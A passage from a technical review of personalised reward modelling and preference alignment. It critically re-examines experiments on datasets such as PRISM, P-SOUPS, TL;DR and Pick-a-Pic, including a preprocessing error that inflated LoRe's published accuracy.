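Li and colleagues' other simulation used Personalized Soups (P-SOUPS), in which GPT-4 chose between replies on behalf of six users, one for each side of the dataset's three dimensions of preference. They tested only the individual user model, so the experiment did not directly test clustering. The individual model's replies beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO 91% of the time on average. They also beat those of the base model, Tulu 7B, 70% of the time when Tulu was given a written statement of the user's preference. However, GPT-4 both supplied the training choices and judged these comparisons, so the trained model could have learned GPT-4's own interpretation of words such as "concise" or "friendly".

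In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, P-SOUPS, Personal-LLM and TL;DR, in which users disagree to different degrees. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users, and each simulated user always prefers the reply its model scores higher. For contrast, they used the real choices of the five most active workers in TL;DR. Most methods used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, as their base model, so the absolute accuracies are mainly of historical interest.

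The table shows three of the methods at the largest training size. "User embeddings" is Li and colleagues' method applied to a reward model. Dong and colleagues describe a learned embedding for each user and do not mention cluster centres, so their users share the base model but not a small set of vectors.

| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagrees | Each user's agreement with the majority | One reward model | Separate reward models | User embeddings |
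|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 51–59% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 33–93% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 81–87% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

User embeddings improved on the single reward model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. The single model failed on P-SOUPS because the dataset is designed to include users with opposite preferences. A prediction that is right for one such user is wrong for the other, so average accuracy can't rise far above 50%. On TL;DR, where the workers followed common criteria, separate models did worse than one model for everyone, because splitting the data left each model with less to train on and the differences between workers were too small to make up for it.

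Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of user embeddings over separate models to learning from all users at once. No two users in P-SOUPS have the same taste, but data from one user can still help the model learn the preferences of a user with the opposite taste. Someone who wants expert answers and someone who wants simple ones both provide evidence about which replies are more expert, and the model only has to learn that they value this in opposite ways. In a linear reward model, three centres, each used with a positive or negative sign, could represent all six users, whereas hard clustering would need six clusters.

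Sharing didn't help when data were scarce, though. With 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, user embeddings scored 55% and separate models 74%. With 10,000, user embeddings were ahead, at 83% to 79%. (The whole dataset has about 53,000 samples, so 1,000 is probably the total for all six users, or roughly 170 each.) These results seem to contradict the rule that pooling is most valuable with little data, because the rule considers only statistical noise and assumes that training finds the best model of the given form. A shared network has to learn to treat the six users differently, which separate models do from the outset. With only six users, each also has to supply a larger share of the data needed to learn the shared part.

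Another of the eight methods also did poorly despite having the information it needed. Dong and colleagues gave one reward model the user's ID as ordinary text at the start of the prompt. The ID was enough to separate the users, but the model stayed at about 50% on P-SOUPS even with the full training set. Learned embeddings, which carry the same information, reached 86%. As with the two-centre result, the difficulty seems to be in training, since a 7-billion-parameter network can certainly distinguish six IDs.

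Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a method works for unusual users. In Personal-LLM, user 8 agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The single reward model predicted that user's choices with 35% accuracy, user embeddings with 57% and a separate model with 71%. For the other seven users, embeddings averaged 88% and separate models 82%. Compared with separate models, embeddings raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points for six of those seven users, but lowered it by 3 points for the seventh and by 14 for user 8. In Li and colleagues' test, the minority did better than the majority, but three of the ten workers had exactly the same preference, so each one's data helped predict the others' choices. No other user shared user 8's preferences in this way.

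Dong and colleagues also warn that fitting a model to individual users can damage its safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax". They fine-tuned a reward model on each dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the safer reply in 92% of the safety tests in RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs with known right answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Safety, one reward model | Safety, separate reward models | Reasoning, one reward model | Reasoning, separate reward models |
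|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further data | 92% | n/a | 84% | n/a |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

Safety losses are largest on P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, and smallest on TL;DR. On all three datasets, the single model lost more safety than the separate models. The damage therefore seems to come more from fine-tuning on these preferences, and perhaps from the contradictory labels a single model has to fit, than from personalisation itself. The model with the user's ID in its prompt also fell to 70% on P-SOUPS, but it hadn't learned to tell the users apart. Dong and colleagues give no safety scores for user embeddings, so the effect of shared vectors on safety is unknown.

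### Clustering users with few labels

Neither Li and colleagues' simulations nor Dong and colleagues' comparison tested cluster centres with little data per person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, although it uses hard clusters and no language model. It clusters users partly to make up for scarce and noisy labels and partly to keep the number of control policies small. Before selling a device such as a powered exoskeleton, a manufacturer has to validate its control software, which is feasible for five policies but not for one per customer.

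Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, first trains an encoder on recorded movements without preference labels. The encoder learns useful features of movement by predicting how the robot's state will change after each action. PREC then fits K reward models on top of the encoder and alternates between assigning each user to the model that best explains their labels and refitting the models. Finally, it trains one control policy per cluster. Park and colleagues' 2024 algorithm alternates between the same two steps, and *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* describes a similar procedure, although Kim and colleagues believe that clustering users while learning their rewards is new.

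The test used 30 scripted users and four simulated walking or running robots. Users differed in how much weight they gave to each of three qualities of movement, such as stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed. They labelled short clips as good or bad, and no two users had to judge the same clips.

Kim and colleagues compared PREC's clusters with the users' true preferences using the silhouette score, which is higher when users are close to their own cluster and far from the next (the maximum is 1). With 50 labels per user, PREC scored 0.64 at two clusters, 0.61 at three and 0.54 at five, while the best alternatives scored 0.62, 0.53 and 0.27 respectively. Learning the clusters and rewards together, as PREC does, therefore helped little with two clusters but much more with five. The alternatives described each user from that user's labels alone and clustered the descriptions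 afterwards, so errors in the individual estimates carried over into the clusters. This was despite some of them having access to the three true qualities, which PREC did not.

The researchers then measured how well the resulting policies satisfied the users. With 50 or 100 labels per user, using three or five clusters gave higher average satisfaction than one pooled policy, separate policies, or methods that learn a continuous embedding for each user. It also did best for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when they corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

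Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user on one of the robots, which Li and colleagues had not done in their experiment with very active workers. With 10 to 50 labels per user, clustering did much better than separate policies, but with 500, separate policies had the highest average satisfaction. Theory predicts this reversal, because more labels reduce noise but not the mismatch between a cluster's reward and its members' preferences. The least satisfied users were a partial exception. With few labels, the pooled policy served them as well or nearly as well as any other method, and it fell behind only as conflicting labels accumulated.

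PREC also provides evidence that training can limit how well a model performs with a fixed number of clusters. If a cluster temporarily has few members, its reward model can overfit to them, and the wrong users may then be assigned to it in the next round. To prevent this, PREC trains each reward model on everyone outside its cluster too, at 5% of the normal weight. Removing this "leak" lowered average satisfaction on all four robots, by 0.008 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. But without the pre-trained encoder, the leak hurt about as often as it helped, so it isn't a reliable fix.

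The scripted users differed in only two independent ways, because each user's three proportions add up to one. Three or five hard clusters can cover this small space fairly well, but they would fit people much less closely if preferences varied in ten independent ways.

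## Results reported on real people's preferences

Li and colleagues ran their largest experiment on PRISM, which records the preferences of real people rather than simulated users. Their claim that cluster-based user models suit large user bases rests on this experiment.

### The PRISM experiment

Li and colleagues treated each turn of a conversation as one comparison between the reply the participant chose and one they rejected. Every model received the conversation so far and a text with the participant's survey answers and stated preferences. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, they trained one model with ordinary DPO and three with P-DPO. One of the P-DPO models had an individual user model, and the other two had cluster-based user models with 10 and 100 centres. Because the ordinary DPO model also received the text, the P-DPO models could outperform it only by learning something from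 people's choices that the text left out.

They trained on 6,431 comparisons and kept 3,982 for testing, including all comparisons from a group of users excluded from training. If they used all 1,500 participants, each user in the training set contributed roughly four to seven training comparisons on average. In theory, shared centres have a large advantage over separate embeddings when there is so little data per person, but seven comparisons are few for learning even ten weights, let alone a hundred.

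GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged the new replies by playing the role of each participant; the participants did not read these replies themselves. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, self-description, instructions for an ideal assistant, three most valued qualities, feedback on the conversation and choices in other turns. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those from ordinary DPO and with the replies participants had originally chosen, picking the better of each pair or declaring a tie.

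The test covered 76 samples from 20 users. The table converts the published percentages into counts. A user counts as a win for the model if it won most often for that user.

| Model | Samples won against ordinary DPO | Samples won against chosen replies | Users won against ordinary DPO | Users won against chosen replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | n/a | 32 (42.1%) | n/a | 5 (25%) |
| Individual | 49 (64.5%) | 46 (60.5%) | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) |
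| Cluster-based, K = 10 | 47 (61.8%) | 47 (61.8%) | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| Cluster-based, K = 100 | 50 (65.8%) | 46 (60.5%) | 13 (65%) | 12 (60%) |

(Li and colleagues' own table prints the figures for ordinary DPO in the rows for contests against ordinary DPO, but their discussion makes clear that the opponent was the chosen reply.)

They conclude that all three personalised models beat both opponents, and that the cluster-based user model performs best.

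### Whether the test can rank the user models

The ranking depends on a few samples. Against ordinary DPO, the model with 100 centres won one more sample than the individual model, and the model with ten centres came last. Against the chosen replies, the model with ten centres came first, again by one sample. Over both opponents, the model with 100 centres won 96 of 152 comparisons, the individual model 95 and the model with ten centres 94. Counting users instead of samples favours clustering more, but the largest gap is 14 users to 11.

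The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 75% for 50 wins out of 76 samples, and 53% to 74% for 49 wins. With only 20 users, the intervals are much wider, at 48% to 85% for 14 wins and 34% to 74% for 11. The intervals for samples are too narrow because they are calculated as if the samples were independent. Each user supplied nearly four samples on average, and GPT-4o's verdicts for the same user are probably similar.

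If the true win rate of the model with 100 centres is 1.3 points higher than the individual model's, as in the table, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 20,000 samples per model when each model has its own samples. Testing both on the same samples would reduce that number, but even the whole test set of 3,982 would probably be too small.

The experiment therefore doesn't establish which user model is best. Giving each person ten weights instead of a full embedding caused no obvious loss, but the two designs may not be equally good, since a true difference of ten points in either direction would also fit these counts.

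### Whether personalisation explains the wins

The evidence that P-DPO beats ordinary DPO is stronger, but how strong depends on the number of ties, which the paper doesn't give. Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. If 24 of the 76 contests between the model with 100 centres and ordinary DPO were ties, each model would have won 26 outright, and both would score 65.8%. For the model with ten centres, 18 ties would be enough to make its score equal to ordinary DPO's.

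The contests with the chosen replies allow a fairer comparison, because ties count in favour of every model there. Ordinary DPO lost 44 of the 76 contests, and the personalised models lost 29 or 30. This gap is a little over twice its standard error if the samples are independent, which suggests a real improvement over ordinary DPO, at least in GPT-4o's judgement.

It is harder to tell whether the improvement comes from knowing the individual user, because Li and colleagues don't report results separately for seen and unseen users. Ten of the 20 users were unseen, so for them the personalised models had only the generic embedding and the text. Suppose each half of the users supplied 38 samples. If the model with 100 centres won 19 comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 19 for the unseen users, it must have won 31 of 38 for the seen users, which would be strong evidence for personal embeddings.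 If it won 25 in each half, the personal embeddings made no visible difference.

The three user models use very different numbers of parameters per person: ten weights, a hundred weights, or about 41,000 numbers if each embedding has ten vectors. Yet they did about equally well, possibly because their advantage comes from something they share, such as the extra trainable vectors in the prompt or the two-part loss. One could test this with a P-DPO model that uses the same embedding for everyone. Li and colleagues define such a uniform user model but report no result for it on PRISM.

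The original Llama 3 8B Instruct is also missing from the comparison. Training with DPO doesn't always improve a model. On P-SOUPS, P-DPO won 89% of contests against the base model and 91% against ordinary DPO. If ordinary DPO made Llama 3's replies worse on PRISM, part of P-DPO's lead may come from avoiding that damage. The researchers trained both kinds of model with the same settings, which is fair, but those settings may not have suited ordinary DPO.

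Using GPT-4o as the judge adds another uncertainty. If it tends to favour one style of reply, a model that writes in that style will win for most users, whatever their tastes. Li and colleagues could have repeated the judgements with another participant's profile in the prompt to see how many verdicts changed, or tested whether GPT-4o predicts the choices participants actually made, but they report neither check. In the example prompt they print, the participant had chosen the longer reply both times, so GPT-4o could infer a preference for length without picking up anything more personal.

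Li and colleagues give one example of the models' replies, and it shows how open to interpretation such judgements are. A participant wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin and, in the original conversation, chose a reply urging moderation. Li and colleagues find that reply preachy and prefer the cluster-based model's, which remarks that attitudes to drinking vary between cultures and asks whether the participant would like to say more. They may be right about this participant, but only the participant could confirm it, and he or she never saw the new reply.

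### The test without user text

Li and colleagues also trained the ten-centre model without any text about the users, so it had to rely on their identifiers. On the same 20 users, it won 39 of 76 samples (51.3%) against ordinary DPO, and 11 of the 20 users. Because ties counted as wins, this is no evidence of an advantage. They then tested it on 70 randomly chosen users with 256 conversation turns, where it won 65.4% of the samples and 51 of the 70 users.

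(The published figure of 65.38% isn't a whole number of wins out of 256, though it matches 170 out of 260. One of the numbers is probably slightly wrong, but the error is too small to matter here.)

The larger test is more precise, with an interval of about 59% to 71% for samples and 61% to 82% for users. But it included only the ten-centre model, so it doesn't compare user models. Li and colleagues also don't state how many of the 70 users were seen in training. Without text, the model has no information about an unseen user, so any wins for such users can't come from personalisation.

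The two tests also show how much results can change with the choice of users. The same model scored 14 points higher on the second group than on the first, while the user models in the main experiment differed by at most four points.

### PAL on summaries and images

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries and images, but only the image preferences were real. For the summaries, they reused Li and colleagues' ten TL;DR workers with simulated length preferences. When trained together with all of OPT-350M, PAL-B with two prototypes predicted 92.8% of the seen workers' choices, 1.7 points more than P-DPO with five centres. The lead is modest, because the PAL figure is a mean over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.95 points and the P-DPO figure is a single result that Li and colleagues published.

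PAL's success with two prototypes supports the view that Li and colleagues' two-centre model did badly on this task because of a problem in training. But the number of prototypes matched the number of planted groups, so the test gives little evidence about how to choose K for real people.

The image experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on top of CLIP-H, a large network that represents images and text as vectors, and left CLIP-H itself unchanged. They mainly compared their model with PickScore, a reward model that gives everyone the same scores. PickScore has 986 million parameters and the small PAL-B model has 6.3 million, hence the claim that PAL learns 156 times fewer parameters.

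The second version of Pick-a-Pic extends the first, and 58% of its usable test pairs also appear in the first version's training or validation data. PickScore was trained on the first version, so Chen and colleagues reported the overlapping pairs separately. The last column below covers only the 7,804 pairs that don't overlap.

| Reward model | Learned parameters | Accuracy, version 1 | Accuracy, version 2 without overlap |
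|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H without further training | none | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| PickScore, trained on version 1 | 986 million | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| PAL-B, trained on version 1 | 6.3 million | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| PAL-B, trained on version 2 | 6.3 million | n/a | 70.5% |

When both were trained on the same data, PAL-B scored slightly below PickScore on the first version of the dataset and two points above it on the new pairs. The reported lead of 2.5 points comes from a comparison in which PAL had the advantage of training on the larger second version. PAL trains fewer parameters, so its training fitted on one consumer graphics card, while PickScore needed eight data-centre processors. But to score an image, PAL still has to run CLIP-H with all its fixed parameters.

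Most of PAL's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic has little to do with differences between people. Chen and colleagues remark that PAL can beat the best earlier model even with one prototype, which gives everyone the same reward. They think strict labelling instructions may have removed much of the disagreement from datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, and they note that a small share of users supplied much of the data. The result is therefore good evidence that a small network on top of fixed features works well, but not that using several prototypes helps.

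To test PAL on preferences that do conflict, the researchers added colour filters to the images and created one group that prefers red tones and another that prefers blue. At the strongest setting, with as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL-B reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward. The lack of a visible benefit from using more than one prototype on the original data therefore probably reflects the data more than a fault in PAL.

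### Clustering TL;DR's labellers

Park and colleagues tested their clustering algorithm on the real choices of TL;DR's labellers. They took the five most active labellers and, to prevent any one from dominating, used 5,373 training and 1,238 validation comparisons from each. They divided the five into two clusters and trained reward models based on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, repeating each experiment three times. For comparison, they trained one ordinary reward model for everyone and a personalised model for each labeller built on shared features.

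With Llama 3 8B, both the clustered and the personalised models predicted choices better than the single reward (p < 0.006 for each difference). Park and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart and don't state the size of the gain. As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues' user embeddings improved on a single reward by only four points in an experiment on the five most active TL;DR workers.

With three runs per method, the p-value mainly shows that the difference is unlikely to come from randomness in training. It doesn't show that clustering would help another five labellers, or members of the public. Using two clusters for five people also saves little, and workers with thousands of comparisons each hardly need their data pooled. Limiting the same workers to 20 or 50 comparisons each would have tested clustering better.

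Personalisation worked better when the researchers trained the last 30% of the language model's layers along with a final layer than when they froze the whole model and trained only the final layer. The shared features therefore matter, and a poor result with fixed features doesn't necessarily mean that K is too small.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (January 2026) set out to test the same algorithm on more workers, but followed a different procedure in practice. The researchers first learned an embedding for each of 21 workers, then split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their embeddings, rather than assigning each worker to the reward model that best explained their choices. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a much smaller language model, and held back 30% of the data for testing.

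| Reward model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One for all 21 workers | 52.1% |
| Group 1's own | 53.2% |
| Group 2's own | 52.7% |

The gains from clustering are only 1.1 and 0.6 points, and all three models are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Dong and colleagues' single reward reached 64% on five TL;DR workers, so the baseline here was probably far from the best available. The single reward's score also covers all 21 workers, while each group model's score covers only one group. If one group's choices are easier to predict, its score can be higher without any benefit from clustering. Testing the single reward separately on each group would remove this problem.

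There is also little evidence that the groups reflect real differences in taste. With eight numbers per embedding, the study reports a similarity of 0.80 between two workers, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chance could produce a similarity this high, because 21 workers make 210 pairs, and about one pair would exceed 0.80 if the embeddings were random. With 16 numbers per embedding, the study highlights different pairs, and the highest similarity it mentions is 0.45. The grouping for the reward models used these longer embeddings. If the groups captured stable tastes, the same workers should have been similar at both sizes.

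### How the experiments compare

These experiments differ in who decided which reply was better, as well as in the number of users and the choice of K.

| Experiment | Who judged | Size of test | K | Single-reward baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, PRISM | GPT-4o playing the participants | 20 users, 76 samples | 10 and 100 | ordinary DPO with the users' text |
| Li and colleagues, PRISM without text | GPT-4o playing the participants | 70 users, 256 turns | 10 | ordinary DPO |
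| Chen and colleagues, summaries | a rule about length | 10 seen workers | 2 | ordinary DPO, using published figures |
| Chen and colleagues, images | the people who chose the images | 7,804 new pairs | one is already enough | PickScore |
| Park and colleagues, TL;DR | paid labellers | 5 workers, 6,190 comparisons | 2 | ordinary reward model |
| *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, TL;DR | paid labellers | 21 workers | 2 | ordinary reward model, near chance |

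Only the PRISM experiment compared different numbers of centres in a large and varied population, but it was also the only one in which people did not judge the new replies. The two TL;DR experiments used real choices, but the labellers had followed common criteria. The image experiment had the strongest single-reward baseline, and one prototype was enough in that experiment.

Li and colleagues could have tested the models more directly on PRISM, whose 3,982 test comparisons record which reply each participant chose. They could have counted how often each model's implicit reward favoured that reply, as they did for TL;DR, without using GPT-4o as a judge. With that many comparisons, the margin of error on each model's accuracy would be about 1.6 points, instead of 11 points for the published win rates. Reporting seen and unseen users separately, and testing a version with one embedding for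 everyone, would show how much of the gain depends on knowing who is asking.

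## Re-runs and controls that test for individual preferences in the same data

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested personalised reward models against a single reward for everyone, on the choices that PRISM's participants actually made. Both groups tested LoRe, a cluster-based user model with a linear reward head, but neither tested Li and colleagues' soft prompts.

### A single reward against personalised rewards

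Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used data from the 1,287 PRISM participants who had held at least six conversations, and from 40 TL;DR labellers. They split the people at random into seen and unseen halves, and each person's comparisons into training and test halves. For TL;DR, they used only 100 or 150 training comparisons per seen labeller, far fewer than in the earlier TL;DR experiments. They repeated the experiments with 20 random splits.

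Most of the methods start from the same frozen vectors from Skywork-Reward V1, a general reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of test choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over seen and unseen users.

| Method | What differs between users | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 per user | TL;DR, 150 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, no further training | nothing | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
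| Single Bradley-Terry reward | nothing | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| PAL | weights on prototypes | 61.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | weights on reward functions | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| VPL | a vector computed from past choices | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPO | past choices, given as input | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | a written persona | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| MRM, Skywork V1 vectors | weights on two reward functions | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
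| MRM, Skywork V2 vectors | weights on two reward functions | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

On PRISM, none of the earlier personalised methods beat the single reward, and the two cluster-based ones scored lower, LoRe by 1.4 points and PAL by 2.9. On TL;DR, LoRe beat the single reward by half a point, but PAL scored lower. PAL's overall score of 64.5% must be a misprint, since it is below its scores for both seen and unseen users, but the correct figure would still be about two points behind the single reward. Cai and colleagues conclude that existing methods have difficulty extracting information about individuals from so few comparisons.

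Their own method, MRM (meta reward modelling), came first in every column. Skywork-Reward V2 predicts choices better than V1 even without further training, so part of MRM's lead comes from better features. With the V1 vectors, MRM leads the single reward by 0.5 points on PRISM and about one point on TL;DR.

MRM has the same form as LoRe but learns the weights differently. Training starts every user from the same weights, adjusts them by one step using a tenth of that user's training comparisons, and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the reward functions to improve those results, with more emphasis on users who still score badly. When Cai and colleagues instead fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, about the same as LoRe and below the single reward.

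It is unclear how much of MRM's lead comes from personalisation. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the starting weights are tiny or the two reward functions nearly cancel, a change that small would rarely alter which reply scores higher for a user. MRM may therefore be mostly a well-trained shared reward. The researchers report that its accuracy on new users rises with the number of examples, so the step seems to have some effect. Scoring every user with the starting weights would measure that effect, but none of their ablations does this.

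They also varied K, the number of reward functions. Going from one to two helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. This plateau could mean that people's preferences vary along very few directions, but the theory also predicts it when each person supplies too few comparisons to estimate more weights. A model whose users all stay close to the same starting point also can't gain much from extra functions. For linear rewards, at least, these results don't support using 10 or 100 centres on PRISM.

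MRM's accuracy was 37.9% on the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. Independent weights gave 35.9% on seen users and 36.1% on unseen ones. Cai and colleagues interpret such scores as evidence that some users have unusual preferences that are hard to learn. However, they selected these users by their test scores, and each PRISM participant has few test comparisons. If every user's choices were equally predictable, at 65%, the worst tenth would average about 37% by chance alone with ten test comparisons each, and about 43% with fifteen. The low figure on PRISM could therefore be mostly bad luck in the test sample.

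### LoRe's published results and the error behind them

LoRe's 63.0% on PRISM is far below the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published, although they used nearly the same procedure, with 643 seen and 643 unseen participants and 20 random splits. The table compares their figures with those from Cai and colleagues' re-run.

| Method | PRISM, published | PRISM, re-run | TL;DR, published | TL;DR, re-run |
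|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 58.0% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| Single Bradley-Terry reward | 62.5% | 64.4% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.9% | 67.6% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 68.3% |

The TL;DR columns use 100 comparisons per seen labeller. In the published results, LoRe beat the single reward by 8.5 points on PRISM and 5.6 on TL;DR. In the re-run, it lost by 1.4 points on PRISM and won by 0.5 on TL;DR. On TL;DR, LoRe did better in the re-run than in the original, but the single reward improved much more, so Bose and colleagues probably trained their single-reward baseline badly.

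The published PRISM result was surprising even without a re-run. Bose and colleagues counted fewer than four training examples per user, yet LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy for both seen and unseen users. Equal scores would be expected if the accuracy came mainly from something about the replies that holds for all users.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found such a feature while preparing *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The preprocessing code that Bose and colleagues released stores the chosen reply as ordinary text but the rejected reply as a Python list, so Skywork-Reward receives the rejected reply inside brackets and quotation marks. A reward that penalises brackets picks the chosen reply almost every time, even on test data, because the brackets appear there too. All K reward functions then converge on the direction that detects the formatting.

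With the released code, Eldagla and colleagues got about 98% accuracy. After they formatted both replies the same way and removed 151 conversation turns that had no rejected reply, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the 59.0% that Skywork-Reward scored on PRISM without further training in their experiments.

They corrected a second error, in an optional penalty that is meant to keep LoRe's reward functions close to Skywork-Reward's linear head. The code loaded a column of an internal matrix instead of the head, so the penalty pulled the reward functions towards an arbitrary direction.

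Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy in accuracy to the preprocessing error, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. The error doesn't fully explain LoRe's published lead on PRISM, because the published figure was 71%, not 98%. The brackets should also have helped the single reward if Bose and colleagues trained it on the same texts, yet it scored only 62.5%. The error is still reason enough to disregard the published lead.

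Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on simulated users from Personal-LLM, with 45 comparisons per seen user. LoRe scored 93.8% against 86.4% for a single reward in the most diverse population, and 96.0% against 93.2% in the least diverse. Each simulated user's reward was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one, which is the same form LoRe assumes. The test therefore shows that LoRe can find shared reward functions when they exist, but not whether real users have them.

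### Separating the shared direction from personal deviations

LoRe's accuracy alone can't show whether its user weights matter, because each set of weights mixes what everyone likes with what one person likes. Eldagla and colleagues' method, RBD (reward basis decomposition), keeps the two apart. If V holds the K shared reward directions as columns, user u's reward for a reply with feature vector h is

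$$r_u = h\cdot V(\bar w + \delta_u),$$

where w̄ is a set of weights common to all users and δ_u is the user's personal deviation. Weights can be positive or negative. Training fits all the parts together and penalises large shared and personal directions separately. Afterwards, setting every δ_u to zero turns the model into a single reward, so the resulting change in accuracy measures what personalisation contributed.

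The features again came from a frozen Skywork-Reward model, with 4,096 numbers per reply. The researchers took 200 users from Community Alignment who had each judged at least 50 English comparisons. They held out whole conversation turns so that comparisons from one turn couldn't appear in both the training and held-out data.

| | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 1,029 |
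| Comparisons per user (median) | 225 in total | 15 in the test set |
| Number of reward directions, K | 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 | 8 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward's own head | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| RBD | 67.0% (full model) | 63.3% (shared direction only) |
| Gain from using a user's own direction instead of another user's | about 0 | about 0 |

On Community Alignment, removing the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across values of K and seeds. The entire three-point improvement over Skywork-Reward therefore came from the shared direction. On PRISM, another participant's direction, chosen at random, predicted a participant's choices as well as their own did. The paper gives less detail for PRISM, where the accuracy figures come from a single split.

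Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalties on personal deviations, from 0 to 16, and the deviations made no measurable difference at any of them, even 0. The tuning procedure had earlier chosen a penalty of 10, the largest value it was allowed to try, which keeps the deviations small and might have suppressed a real effect. The deviations also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

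In the same experiment, LoRe scored about 61%, three points below Skywork-Reward. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices, compared with RBD's 72.5%, so it had memorised individual comparisons. The researchers ran LoRe without its penalty, so the comparison mainly shows how much a penalty helps when each reward function has 4,096 coefficients. With K = 1, where LoRe's constraints give everyone the same reward, it nearly matched Skywork-Reward.

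RBD also failed to personalise for people it had not trained on. The researchers held the shared parts fixed and fitted deviations for 60 new users. Giving every new user the shared direction resulted in 66.6% accuracy. Fitting deviations to five comparisons per user lowered this to 65.4%. With 50 comparisons per user, accuracy was 66.1%, still no better than the shared direction alone.

The shared direction replicates well within a dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two groups and fitted each separately. The first group's direction predicted the second group's choices with 67.0% accuracy, against 67.2% for the second group's own. The direction doesn't simply reward length, since choosing the longer reply matched people's choices only 50.8% of the time. It partly matches concepts such as confidence and helpfulness, but how closely depended on which language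 model wrote the examples defining each concept.

The direction transfers poorly across datasets. The one fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork-Reward's 63.6% on the same split. Some of the preferences users share within a dataset may therefore reflect how the data was collected, for example which models wrote the replies and what instructions annotators received.

### Controls with planted preferences

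A method can fail to find individual preferences because there are none or because it cannot detect them. To check whether RBD could detect such preferences, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data in which they had planted some.

One test used 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some qualities of a reply and disliked others. All users judged replies from the same pool of 1,200, giving 14,400 comparisons. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users wanted opposite replies. A single direction shared by all users scored 52.2%, while each user's own direction scored 91.1%. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction beat another user's by 40 points. On the real datasets, that gap was about zero.

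This test was easy in some respects. RBD scored 89% even with K = 1, so the planted population must consist largely of two opposed camps. The artificial users were perfectly consistent, and the researchers left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Even so, RBD often failed to tell similar users apart. In a further test, only about half of the recovered directions were closest to the right user's direction.

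The other control used PRISM's real replies and 15 comparisons per user, close to the amount in the original data. The researchers chose a direction in the feature space, removed any existing preference along it, and divided users into two groups. They then gave the groups opposite preferences by shifting the difference between the chosen and rejected replies one way along that direction for one group and the other way for the other. Accuracy rose from 54% with no shift to 83% with a shift half as long as the typical difference between replies.

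This shows that 15 comparisons are enough to detect two strongly opposed groups, but the planted signal was very strong. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a difference spread evenly over all directions has a component of about 1/64 of its length along any one of them. The planted shift was half the difference's length, which is 32 times that component. Real differences aren't spread evenly, so the factor may be smaller for directions in which replies vary a lot. The only other nonzero strength reported was eight times higher. The control therefore can't rule out that RBD would miss a moderate preference.

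Eldagla and colleagues say that their result concerns only what a linear reward can recover from one model's features in two datasets, and that it doesn't prove that individual preferences are absent. A nonlinear user model, such as Li and colleagues' soft prompt, might still find something that RBD cannot. But Li and colleagues' PRISM experiment lacked a control model with the same embedding for everyone, and the result makes that control more important, because a better shared reward was enough to produce a gain on the same dataset.

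### Possible reasons for the missing personal signal

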